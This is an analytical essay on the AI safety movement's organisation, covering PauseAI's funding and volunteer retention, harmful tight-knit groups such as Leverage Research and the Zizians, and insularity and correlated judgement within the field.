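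The split is awkward because a federation can discipline its chapters and still have no say over the best-known group using its name in the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based. Removing people doesn't end a dispute either. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Elmore had earlier thrown Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI for wanting to break the law, and they campaigned under a new name.

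PauseAI also uses training weekends, called PauseCons, to keep its chapters together. About 60 volunteers came to the first, in London in June 2025. A volunteer who had been there started and funded one in Brussels the following February, which about 80 people from fifteen countries attended. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* explains that the group moved the Brussels event from December because several attendees and speakers couldn't come so close to Christmas.

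Within weeks of the Brussels weekend, attendees founded PauseAI Belgium, and the German chapter gained another full-time organiser. People willing to cross Europe for a weekend of lobbying practice might have done these things anyway, but a conference can introduce people from the same country who had been working alone, and it does this better than a video call. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee says they found the programme motivating and PauseAI's strategy more reasonable than expected. But da Rui and Fournes admit that their first team retreat produced nothing clear.

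### The money that ran out in October

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. According to Fournes, the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024. In June 2026, PauseAI said its money would last until October.

It now had salaries to pay, so it needed $300,000 a year just to keep the executive team and hold two PauseCons. With about $1 million a year, it would hire a policy director, a job it had already advertised in September 2025. It would also hire a fundraiser, so that it would "never again" be "one grant away from closing".

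PauseAI UK was in a worse position. It cost around £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI Global could fund it only until the end of June. The group reported in the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK* that its appeal had raised about £5,000, enough for eighteen days.

PauseAI had its biggest-ever rush of volunteers shortly before October. After Coxon's resignation, Fournes wrote *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, which asked people in AI safety to stop their other work for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. He had already told readers that a large donation should extend PauseAI's funds by two months. If that money also ran out, PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers.

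PauseAI stayed open. In October, the Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva reposted described it as a confederation of groups in 17 countries. PauseAI UK also survived and advertised a march in London for 21 November, according to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing*. But the donation would have paid for Global only until about December, and it is unclear what will fund it in 2027.

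The French chapter has another source of income, its more than one hundred paying members. It employs its own staff, and da Rui and Fournes call it their first self-sustaining chapter. Members' fees would make a chapter less dependent on a few donors, but covering PauseAI UK's £100,000 would take about 1,700 people paying £5 a month each, nearly three times PauseAI's worldwide membership in September 2025.

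Limited funding may also change how a group behaves. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that underfunded groups develop a "scarcity mindset" and miss chances to do something ambitious. Vael Gates used to run a grassroots group and was asking for money on behalf of several, so this judgement isn't neutral. But the argument does fit the situation of a group that has to decide in June whether to book a hall for November.

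### Teams that survive without staff

Gates's group was Humans in Control, founded in January 2026. It wants AI to matter in the 2028 American presidential election and is starting in states that vote early in the primaries. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams, a structure organisers call a snowflake model. The group accepts donations from employees of frontier companies but not from their founders or top executives.

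In August, Gates handed over to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, who had more experience of building a grassroots organisation. Warnow had already worked closely with Gates and the team, so this handover relied less on luck than the one in Oxford.

Humans in Control has shown that people will join teams and give talks. It says the more important questions are whether they stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that can continue "without close staff direction", but adds that it is too early to answer them.

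Suppose each leader in a group without staff trains an average of *r* new leaders before quitting. If the group starts with 20 leaders, it has 20*r* in the next generation and 20*r*² in the one after. After three generations, it has about ten leaders if *r* is 0.8 and about 35 if *r* is 1.2.

Staff can hide a low *r*. If they train six extra leaders in every generation and *r* is 0.8, the number of leaders settles at 6/(1 − 0.8), or 30. The group looks stable for years, then starts to shrink when the staff leave. So Humans in Control can't answer the question it has asked by counting active teams. It would need to leave some teams alone for a few months and see what happened.

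In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han studied why some groups keep their members active. She compared local chapters within two national associations, one for environmental causes and one for doctors. She paired chapters in similar places where one chapter's members were much more active than the other's, then used observation, interviews and surveys to find out what the chapters did differently. Comparing chapters of the same association helped to rule out its cause and national reputation as explanations.

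Han found that chapters worked in three ways. In some, a few "lone wolves" did nearly everything themselves, relying on their expertise. Mobilisers asked as many people as possible to do something quick, such as sign a petition. Organisers gave members responsibility for part of a shared project, put them in touch with one another and coached them. The most active chapters combined mobilising with organising, so they had many supporters and people able to lead them. Han's field experiments suggested that members were more willing to act when the association had first taken an interest in them.

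The chapters hadn't adopted their methods at random, and it is easier to give people responsibility if they are already keen, so members' existing enthusiasm could explain part of the difference. Han was also mainly explaining participation, and a chapter with many active members can still lose votes.

PauseAI cites Han in support of its plan to have organisers train more organisers. Her distinction fits what happened in its Australian chapter. One volunteer spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, then had a meeting with a staff member that went badly. The chapter now shares sample emails and the replies they got, and an experienced volunteer can come to the first meeting. It also offers to meet a member of parliament on a volunteer's behalf, though the volunteer learns less that way.

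The time available for organising may not carry over to AI campaigns. Training leaders takes months, and many AI campaigners think they have only a few years. If a generation takes a year and AGI is two years away, an *r* of 1.2 turns 20 leaders into only 29. In that case, sending one more email to the whole mailing list could achieve more. The case for organising is stronger if AGI takes longer to arrive, or if a group needs people who can absorb a sudden crowd of newcomers, as PauseAI did in September.

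### Burnout and despair

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety volunteers well enough to say how common burnout is. The evidence is mostly first-hand accounts. The Oxford organiser described constant low-level stress and a feeling of always being behind. Telling the others was hard because it felt like a personal failure. The Australian volunteer left that first meeting confused and demoralised.

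Raising money can wear people down too. Elmore, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, recalls spending a huge amount of time answering donors' questions for a funding vote. Her group ranked well but didn't get the prize money. Some donors gave separately, but she no longer thought it worth her energy to persuade effective altruists.

Volunteers in many causes would recognize these troubles, but people who expect a catastrophe soon have another reason not to rest. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast on careers that do good, believes 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, she says she would like to have a normal job with normal hours and think about having a second child. She won't, because she couldn't live with herself if she gave the year less than everything.

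Anyone who follows Rodriguez's reasoning will find it hard to take a weekend off, especially if they run a group that depends on one or two people, though she doesn't say she is burnt out. Fournes, who described himself as "hopeful, stressed, terrified, ecstatic", asked for a few days of overtime. People can recover from that if the next emergency doesn't come too soon. PauseAI had already sent out an urgent call in 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation followed within months.

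Groups mostly try to keep working together by making the work more pleasant and sharing it out. PauseAI tells local organisers to match tasks to what people enjoy, hold social events and keep recruiting so the group can survive when some members lose interest. In Australia, volunteers can talk over a difficult meeting with someone who has done it before. The Oxford organiser advised treating energy as limited, like time or money, and telling colleagues when it was running low.

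Despair is a separate problem from exhaustion, since a well-rested person can still think that nothing will help. Da Rui and Fournes think people are more likely to stay if they have a defined job and if meetings make them more capable and better connected. Emma, the bartender who joined Pull the Plug, said she wanted to show other people that they didn't have to feel powerless. Perhaps taking action relieves despair, or perhaps the people who despair most never come to a meeting. Groups could contact the volunteers who led teams a year ago and ask those who stopped why they did.

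## Tight-knit groups that harmed their members or others

Close friends, a shared purpose and plenty to do help keep volunteers involved, but in a few groups around the rationalist community they also made it very hard to leave. A high-demand group claims most of a member's time, relationships and beliefs, and makes it hard to leave. Some are good for their members. Three that did harm were Leverage Research, a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, and the Zizians, whom police and prosecutors have linked to six violent deaths.

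Most of what is known about Leverage and Black Lotus comes from former members. Prosecutors are the main source on the Zizians, who have almost no former members. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups. They included Brennan's former partners and former clients, which made their answers unusually frank but the inquiry less independent.

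### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011 to improve the world by first understanding human psychology. It wasn't an AI safety organisation, and most of its researchers decided early on that nobody could pursue AI safely, but it shared recruits and donors with the AI safety movement. One early employee had been a visiting fellow at MIRI, and the software billionaire Jaan Tallinn gave Anders his first $100,000. In 2013, Leverage hosted the first EA Global, effective altruism's main conference, in its house in Oakland.

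Lydia Laurenson recorded sixteen interviews with Anders for *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026). She describes members using "charting", a technique Anders invented. They drew boxes and arrows connecting a person's actions to the beliefs behind them, looked for the belief that caused an unwanted habit, and tried to change it. One man traced his discomfort around strangers to his ideas about who counts as creepy, and felt calmer afterwards. A woman says her cluster headaches have been much better for more than eight years. But sessions could end in screaming or hours of shaking, and recruiters read candidates a list of side effects that included severe depression and paranoia.

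In 2017, Leverage added bodywork, a form of alternative medicine that uses touch. Emily Crotteau, who practised it, called a safety meeting in July 2018 because people were getting fevers, headaches and crippling fear. Her colleagues also reported panic attacks and paralysis. Crotteau wanted to slow the research down, and says Anders rebuked her for making others less willing to experiment. He says he thought her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. Money made it harder to slow down, because bodywork impressed donors and Anders had promised the investor Peter Thiel that Leverage would find or create ten "masters" of their disciplines within three years.

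By late 2018, some members believed that harmful "intention objects", which a few called demons, could pass between people like germs. Tee Barnett's colleagues told him he was unknowingly spreading them and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left his subgroup. Members call these months the Intention War. Anders broke up most of the organisation in June 2019.

Much of the trouble was more ordinary. Colleagues lived together, dated one another and acted as one another's therapists. Leaders controlled some of the housing, and foreign employees needed their jobs to keep their visas. Anders, who had open relationships with people at Leverage, began a secret relationship with a colleague while involved with another employee. He told Laurenson this was "the worst thing I've done". In a formal complaint, a woman accused another senior figure of sexual abuse. An internal investigation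 concluded that he had "acted with bad judgment", and he denies any wrongdoing.

A 2021 LessWrong post, *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, describes an agreement that stopped Leverage members from publishing almost anything. One person got a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics. Outsiders therefore heard little until later that year, when Zoe Curzi, a former Leverage researcher, published an essay describing months of near-constant terror of mental invasion and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In the discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had visited for a couple of months in 2014 said that much of her account was true and the rest fitted what they had seen.

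Former colleagues disputed parts of Curzi's account. Curzi believed that at least one person had suffered a "psychic break", by which she probably meant a psychotic episode. Laurenson contacted the person Curzi most likely had in mind. That person denied it, and their boss agreed. Laurenson found little evidence of psychotic breaks at Leverage, but she did find lasting harm. James Dama, a physicist who joined in 2017, still has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive.

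Anders published the results of an internal inquiry in 2022. It attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulty of an unusual and emotionally intense project. Dama and Crotteau, who both took part, now say it "whitewashed" what happened. People with the worst experiences may also have chosen not to participate in the inquiry.

Laurenson isn't a neutral reporter either. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, she says that Dama is a close friend and that she withdrew the article from *New York Magazine* because she feared it would be subtly hostile to Leverage. She then accepted $35,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also supported PauseAI US. Tallinn finances the fund, though she says she was told he had no part in her grant. David Z. Morris, a journalist and critic of effective altruism, calls the resulting article paid propaganda in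 *Crying Through the Walls*.

The conflict of interest is real, but a propagandist would probably have left out the secret relationship, the rebuke to Crotteau and the complaint of whitewashing. Laurenson also hired professional fact-checkers. They could check dates and quotations but couldn't correct for her sympathy with the spiritual side of the story, and she thinks members may have discovered something real.

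### Black Lotus

Black Lotus based its beliefs partly on *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game. Its leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, had a lot of control over the others because he supposedly understood the belief system best. Former members reported sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. One of them thought Dill had done even more damage by teaching that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves. It took his followers a long time to trust anyone again.

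When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask several others to talk to the objector. If three of them thought Dill was wrong and one thought he was right, he sent only the one who agreed with him, so the objector never heard from the other three.

The camp also helped some members. One man had spent years in a dead-end job before Dill put him in charge of construction. He found he could lead a team of a dozen, and he was proud of what they built. Another member said the camp was wonderful when Dill was away.

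### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group around Jack LaSota, a transgender woman known as Ziz. They are vegan anarchists, and many are computer scientists. They came out of the Bay Area's rationalist community and hold radical views on animal rights, gender and AI. None of the six deaths linked to the group came from an attack on an AI company or its executives. The table follows the count in the Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) and updates the Pennsylvania case.

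| Event | Who died | Charges and latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the landlord Curtis Lind, California, 2022 | A member of the group | Two members were awaiting trial in January 2026 |
| Shooting at a house in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle has faced murder charges since June 2026 and has denied killing them |
| Killing of Lind, California, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge |
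| Shootout with border agents, Vermont, January 2025 | The agent David Maland and a member, Felix Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder; in January 2026, prosecutors were seeking the death penalty |

By mid-November 2026, no one appears to have been convicted for any of these deaths, and judges had mostly ruled on procedure. The deaths described as "linked" also differ greatly. An agent shot Bauckholt after Youngblut allegedly opened fire, whereas prosecutors say the killing of the Zajkos was planned.

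The Pennsylvania case is circumstantial. Tanner Rouse, the district attorney, admitted he had no "smoking gun", according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded two people arriving, and enhanced audio picked up the word "Mom". PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) adds that casings from the house matched a gun that someone had fired at Michelle Zajko's home in Vermont. Investigators also say they found her list of mistakes, such as leaving the casings behind. Law & Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports that investigators don't know who pulled the trigger and that in June they had yet to arrange Zajko's transfer from Maryland. Zajko had already denied the accusation in a 20-page letter, which her lawyer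 released in April 2025, according to CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania*.

LaSota faces no charge over any of the killings. Police arrested her in rural Maryland in February 2025 with Zajko and another member, Daniel Blank. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive, and on 12 November 2026 she won permission to represent herself, as Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. The right-wing journalist Andy Ngo covered the same hearing in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, an article openly hostile to her. It reports that Maryland suspended its own case against her in August, and that doubts about her fitness to stand trial had held up the federal case for months. Her lawyer had asked for her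 release because she had spent about 20 months in custody. The lawyer expected sentencing guidelines of 15 to 21 months if a jury convicted her.

Brennan traces the violence to an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which the Zizians were supposed to escalate whenever anyone threatened them. The idea resembles an ordinary argument for deterrence. If everyone knows you'll fight back regardless of the consequences, nobody gains by threatening you. But deterrence works only on people who know about your policy and are free to back down. A police officer making a traffic stop usually doesn't know about the policy and won't back down, so following it leads to a gunfight.

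Members had argued for this theory for years before the violence, which fits Brennan's account. But Brennan couldn't interview former members and admits that any claim about life inside the group is speculative. Several accounts of the group's motives also assume that the defendants did what prosecutors say.

### How a group might come to do harm

Brennan's interviewees describe a process that begins with the belief that the world depends on the group. Someone who thinks a project lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million can value it at 8,000 lives, since about eight billion people are alive today. A member's sleep, savings or relationship looks trivial by comparison. Dill persuaded some people that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so no sacrifice to cheer him up seemed too large to them.

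Members then lose touch with people outside, often without anyone planning it. Leverage provided meals, transport, therapy and help with mail. Its staff also got tired of defending it at parties and went to fewer of them. Members who wanted to know whether an idea was reasonable ended up asking people who already believed it.

A group with fewer outside interests talks more about itself. One interviewee remembered ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that a person meant to let their comrades down. Such conversations are hard to finish because no result can settle them. The accused person can always look deeper into their own motives, and tiredness makes every feeling seem more important.

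Somebody must eventually decide whose account of a person's mind is correct, and in Black Lotus that was Dill. He attributed outsiders' choices to hidden selfishness, which also gave his followers a reason to ignore outsiders' criticism of him. At Leverage, Barnett's colleagues claimed to sense intention objects on him whether or not he could sense them himself, so he had no way to prove them wrong.

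Although rationalists pride themselves on thinking for themselves, Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that some hand their thinking over to others, "but not to the typical authorities". Once people distrust ordinary experts, they may look for an unusual one. Rationalists also admire anyone who follows an argument to its conclusion and acts on it, even if that means breaking rules. This helped them early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they were right about masks. It is more dangerous when a wrong argument leads them to conclude that they should hurt someone.

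The most vulnerable members have the most trouble leaving. Many people in the harmful groups were poor, mentally ill or survivors of abuse. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were especially likely to join. A member who can't afford another room in the Bay Area has a strong reason to accept the group's explanation of why they are unhappy.

The process doesn't fit every case. Leverage had a powerful founder, but Brennan's interviewees said its abuse had no single culprit and that people who hurt others were often suffering themselves. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so nobody had much chance to isolate him or wear him down. The interviewee who described people sitting in a house with the curtains drawn, talking endlessly, didn't think the Zizians were an example, but Brennan thinks they probably were.

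### Outside tasks and inward talk

Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also asked a lot of its members. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed. He believed humanity's future depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. The other members helped him learn useful skills and become less depressed. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety. Another interviewee recalled writing LessWrong posts, helping someone immigrate and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

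Brennan concludes that groups tend to work well when they focus on something outside the group, such as writing papers or learning a trade, and badly when they spend their time on members' psychology. An outside task lets people find out that they are wrong, because a program can crash or an editor can reject a paper regardless of what the group's leader thinks of the person who wrote it.

The best evidence for this comes from inside Leverage, where teams shared a founder and donors and often lived in the same building. Interviewees said the team building a cryptocurrency, Reserve, was among the more functional ones, while teams that spent ten hours at a time on charting had a reputation for being cultish even among their colleagues. But Leverage didn't assign people to teams at random. The people with the worst problems may have chosen the psychology work because they wanted help, and groups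 that are already falling apart have more to talk about.

Black Lotus does not fit Brennan's rule well, because its members had an outside task, building a Burning Man camp in the desert by a fixed date. The construction work was very good for one member but did nothing to stop Dill. An outside task may protect people only if it also gives them colleagues outside the group or a reason to overrule the leader.

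### MIRI, CFAR and effective altruism

Curzi's essay led Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, to write about her own experience. In October 2021 she published an account on LessWrong comparing MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, with Leverage. She described secrecy about research, intense fear of what AI might do and her psychotic episode in 2017.

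Many commenters thought the comparison was unfair. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, put more of the blame on a separate social circle Taylor had belonged to, and she disputed that. Both explanations could be partly right, since an employer can make someone anxious and friends can make the anxiety worse. We can't tell from one person's illness how much each contributed.

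One commenter in *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* had visited several of these organisations and rated them on how much they could distort a person's sense of reality. Leverage scored about nine, and none of the others, including MIRI and CFAR, scored above seven. This is one person's impression, and a score of seven isn't very reassuring. Brennan says CFAR sometimes blurred the line between teaching, management and therapy, but far less than Leverage did. CFAR mostly tested its exercises on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped exercises that didn't seem to help.

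In February 2023, *Time* magazine reported that seven women had described sexual harassment, coercion or assault in the effective altruism community. A trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, resigned that month after acknowledging that one of the accounts was about him. The charity hired a law firm to investigate his behaviour and the response of its community health team, which handles complaints.

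This kind of harm can also happen when people don't live together in a closed house. In a small field, the same person may be a colleague, a date and an adviser on grants, so a woman who complains about him may be risking her career. The community health team also belonged to the charity on whose board the man sat, so even a conscientious team would have found it hard to look independent.

### How unusual is this?

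Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. Most rationalists have never belonged to one, and Brennan describes the wider community as mainly a place for mutual support and vegan barbecues. One interviewee suspected that rationalists go wrong no more often than other people but do so in more interesting ways, and a murder with a philosophical motive does get more attention than one over money.

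No one knows how often tight-knit groups in comparable subcultures harm their members or others, so nobody can say whether rationalist groups do better or worse. Start-ups, theatre companies, churches and meditation centres also bring ambitious people together for long hours, and some of them do terrible harm. Six deaths is a shocking number for a small community, but one circle of people accounts for all of them, so they are weak evidence of the risk in an ordinary group house.

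Brennan also chose most of the cases because they had gone wrong. Suppose six of 300 close-knit groups did serious harm, and five of those six spent hours discussing members' psychology. If 60 of the 300 groups did this, 8.3% of them caused serious harm, compared with 0.4% of the rest, which is twenty times the rate. If 200 did, the figures are 2.5% and 1%, only two and a half times the rate. Interviews about the six harmful groups couldn't distinguish between these two cases. Even in the first case, 55 of the 60 groups that spent hours discussing members' psychology did no serious harm.

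Benton House is a useful comparison because it shows that idealism, shared housing and vulnerable members aren't enough to cause a disaster, but it is only one case. The lack of figures doesn't show that the community is safe, because people who leave a bad group may be too ashamed or frightened to tell anyone. Those who signed Leverage's secrecy agreement had an extra reason to keep quiet.

### Safeguards

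Leverage warned recruits about side effects, and its members repeatedly watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" to avoid becoming a cult. Crotteau also raised the dangers openly at a meeting. These precautions did not prevent the harm. The warnings may even have made alarming symptoms seem normal, since staff told Dama that the screams he heard through the walls were a standard result of the psychology programme.

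Brennan mostly advises individuals to keep some independence. They should have friends outside the community, keep work, housing and therapy separate, and do things whose success they can measure. They should be wary of a group that spends many tense hours on its members' feelings, and of any long argument that hurting someone is acceptable. Brennan also suggests that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", things a person shouldn't do however good the argument for them seems.

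Some of the advice is for the community, whose members should stay in friendly contact with anyone whose group is going wrong, rather than attack the group and make them defend it. They should also be honest about the chances of a career in AI safety and stop treating lives spent outside the field as pointless. MATS, for example, turned away about 17 in every 18 applicants in the summer of 2026. People who believe the world is ending and can't get a job preventing it may join whichever group will take them.

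There is little evidence on how well any of these safeguards work. Leverage is now much smaller and its employees no longer live together, but so much else has changed that any improvement can't be credited to the housing rule. The safeguard with the best support is giving people a way out. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, and that a major reason is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. A donor could test this cheaply by paying the first few months' rent for anyone who wants to leave a group house, and asking them a year later whether they would have stayed without the money.

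Complaint systems are harder to judge, because a good one may receive more complaints than a bad one. An annual anonymous survey could ask people whether they had experienced misconduct, whether they had reported it and what happened next. If the number of incidents stayed the same while the share reported rose from 10% to 40%, the number of complaints would quadruple, and the community would look worse even though its complaint system had improved.

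## Closed circles, shared opinions and dependence on a few donors

Most people in AI safety have never belonged to a high-demand group, but many have read the same few authors, know the same people and apply to the same funders. Capable people in that position can all make the same mistake, and they have little reason to look for it because everyone around them agrees.

### Counting independent judgements

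Suppose ten researchers all say that a plan will fail. A newcomer who hears them can't tell whether each studied it alone, which would make ten judgements, or whether one studied it and the other nine took her word for it, which would make only one.

Suppose a researcher working alone answers yes-or-no questions like this correctly 70% of the time, and the newcomer starts with no opinion. If ten researchers reach the same answer independently, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the first, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for one researcher.

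Some people check before they agree. Suppose each of the nine reads the first researcher's argument, never rejects a sound argument, and has a one in five chance of spotting a flaw. If the argument is flawed, the chance that all nine miss the flaw is about 13%. Their agreement then raises the probability that she is right from 70% to about 95%, which is worth slightly more than three independent judgements. But if all nine learned the subject from the same book, they may all miss the same flaw, and their checking adds much less.

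Averaging people's numerical estimates, such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* people's errors have the same spread and any two people's errors have correlation *ρ*, the average of their estimates is as good as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two. A few people who learned from different sources would add more than hundreds who learned from the same ones. Nobody seems to have measured *ρ* for AI safety.

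### How opinions come to match

Newcomers often meet the arguments in a reading group. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that they may skim the texts and leave believing conclusions they couldn't defend. Some notice that they are confused and accept the conclusion anyway. The post says such people might still do useful work. That seems plausible for someone who builds testing software, but not understanding the arguments is more of a problem for someone who leads the next reading group.

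Outsiders can also mistake a few sources for many. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI, says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists pay to place journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that some of these fellows already share the AI safety field's assumptions. She adds that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the hundred most influential people in AI come from that field, so readers may take its views for the consensus. The fellowships don't prove that any fellow slanted a story, and the people on the lists may be there because they are influential.

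People who disagree may leave, which makes the remaining group look more united. In *Here are my rules of thumb for improving communication*, a long-standing effective altruist describes feeling alienated as AGI took over the movement. The writer doesn't believe AGI is near and now disagrees with most of what effective altruism is about. Suppose 60 of a group's 100 members expect AGI soon. If half of the other 40 leave, the share rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind.

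Jobs and grants can have a similar effect. In a field this small, the person who made an argument may later review a grant application from someone who doubts it. The doubter may therefore keep quiet, even if the reviewer would be fair.

### What Ahmed and colleagues observed

Ahmed began studying the field in 2022. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had noticed a close-knit group at AI events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She wanted to see what would happen when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put money into it.

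She and four co-authors published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They examined four of the field's activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. They give the example of an imagined computer science student who joins a society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models. The student meets new people at each stage but comes across hardly any new sources, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums that inspired the career.

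Ahmed met people wearing effective altruism clothing who told her they liked the community but didn't accept all its ideas.

The study explains how opinions could spread through the field, but it doesn't measure how many members copied their opinions from others. It also deliberately excludes other communities, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Its authors are critics of the field, and the journal issue it appeared in collected papers on power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. Contributors to the issue reviewed one another's work. The editors thought earlier reviewers had been protecting their own community from criticism. They may have been right, but critics who review one another can also share blind spots.

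Other research gives a mixed picture of how closed the field is. *Whose Safety?* cites a study of co-authorship in which safety and ethics researchers mostly worked apart. In its own analysis of 69,290 conference papers, only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. However, a language model sorted every paper into a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore normally have counted as ethics, which partly explains the low number. A 2026 sociology paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, maps collaborations in AI safety and finds people with hybrid credentials who connect universities with companies. This is evidence against a sealed community, though someone can work in both places without meeting anyone who doubts the field's assumptions.

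### Seventeen experts on the community's mistakes

Insiders complain about insularity too. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts a standard list of questions, including whether the community had made any big mistakes. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* summarises their answers. Nine thought the community had relied too much on abstract theory, particularly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Eight called it too insular, and six criticised how it communicates. Four thought members didn't think for themselves enough.

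The eight meant different things by "insular". Some regretted the field's dismissal of AI ethics or its distance from universities. Others thought that computer scientists ignored the social sciences, or that jargon such as "p(doom)", meaning a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, put newcomers off. Ajeya Cotra criticised researchers, including some at MIRI, for keeping results secret, because work that few people see gets little criticism. Elmore suspected that rationalists had kept the circle small to avoid people they considered stupid. A commenter on LessWrong hadn't seen this and attributed the field's habits to a "trauma response" after scientists had ignored it for twenty years.

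These numbers are minimums, because the interviewer didn't put every complaint to every expert. The 17 experts may also not have been fully independent. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* thought they were culturally and intellectually close to Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor. If so, the experts behind the eight complaints about insularity could partly have been repeating one another.

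The experts also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted the movement to sound less extreme, while David Krueger thought people were too afraid to say that AI might take over.

### People who felt shut out

*The Seeker's Game* tells the stories of people around the Bay Area's effective altruism and AI safety scene. One of them, Adrian, liked to ask at parties whether there might be a global consciousness. People gave him odd looks, so he became more reserved and now has less trouble fitting in. He thinks by free association and in parables, and he feels he has to hide this when he writes for LessWrong.

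The author formally interviewed fewer than ten people, spoke casually to about 30, and picked stories that seemed typical or surprising, so the stories can't show how common Adrian's experience is. People who came to talk about AI risk could also reasonably get tired of hearing about global consciousness. But a newcomer who learns to keep quiet about odd ideas may also keep quiet about a good one.

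People with relevant expertise can have trouble too. One expert told Bo and colleagues that it was hard to connect specialists in human-centred AI with people who wanted to learn from them. Another said AI safety didn't yet accept studies of people as a necessary part of evaluating AI. Even at conferences meant for both safety and ethics researchers, safety dominated because its groups "have money and presence". None of these accounts comes from someone who attended one event, felt unwelcome and never returned.

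### The belief that nobody could slow AI

For years, many people in AI safety dismissed the idea of slowing AI down. In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher who had spent months arguing with them, listed their reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Some objected that campaigners would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers would reach AGI first. Some couldn't even convince AI professors of the danger, so worldwide coordination seemed impossible to them. Others feared losing the goodwill of friends who built AI, or thought regulators wouldn't understand the technology. Some preferred fast progress because they expected it to be smoother or thought safety work was most useful just before dangerous systems arrived.

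Grace also suspected that people had less respectable motives, such as hoping to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring, loving the research, or hating to find themselves on the side of the Luddites.

She replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. Economic incentives can also be weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

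Coordination doesn't always need a world treaty. Researchers can refuse certain work, journals can hold back dangerous details, and a practice can become shameful. Grace thought her colleagues treated any force above zero as if it were unlimited, and so saw no value in rules that could delay some projects but not stop them all.

A weakness of her examples is that she lists technologies people managed to slow but doesn't count the ones they tried and failed to slow. A country would gain little by being the only one to clone humans, whereas a government might expect AGI to bring military power. Nuclear weapons, also on her list, are a closer comparison to AGI. Most countries don't have them, but several that felt threatened built them.

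Her point about ambition is harder to answer. People worked for fifteen years on designing a godlike AI that was perfectly safe because they thought they might succeed. They regarded an agreement among a few companies and governments as a fantasy and had not tried to reach one, although both tasks are extremely hard.

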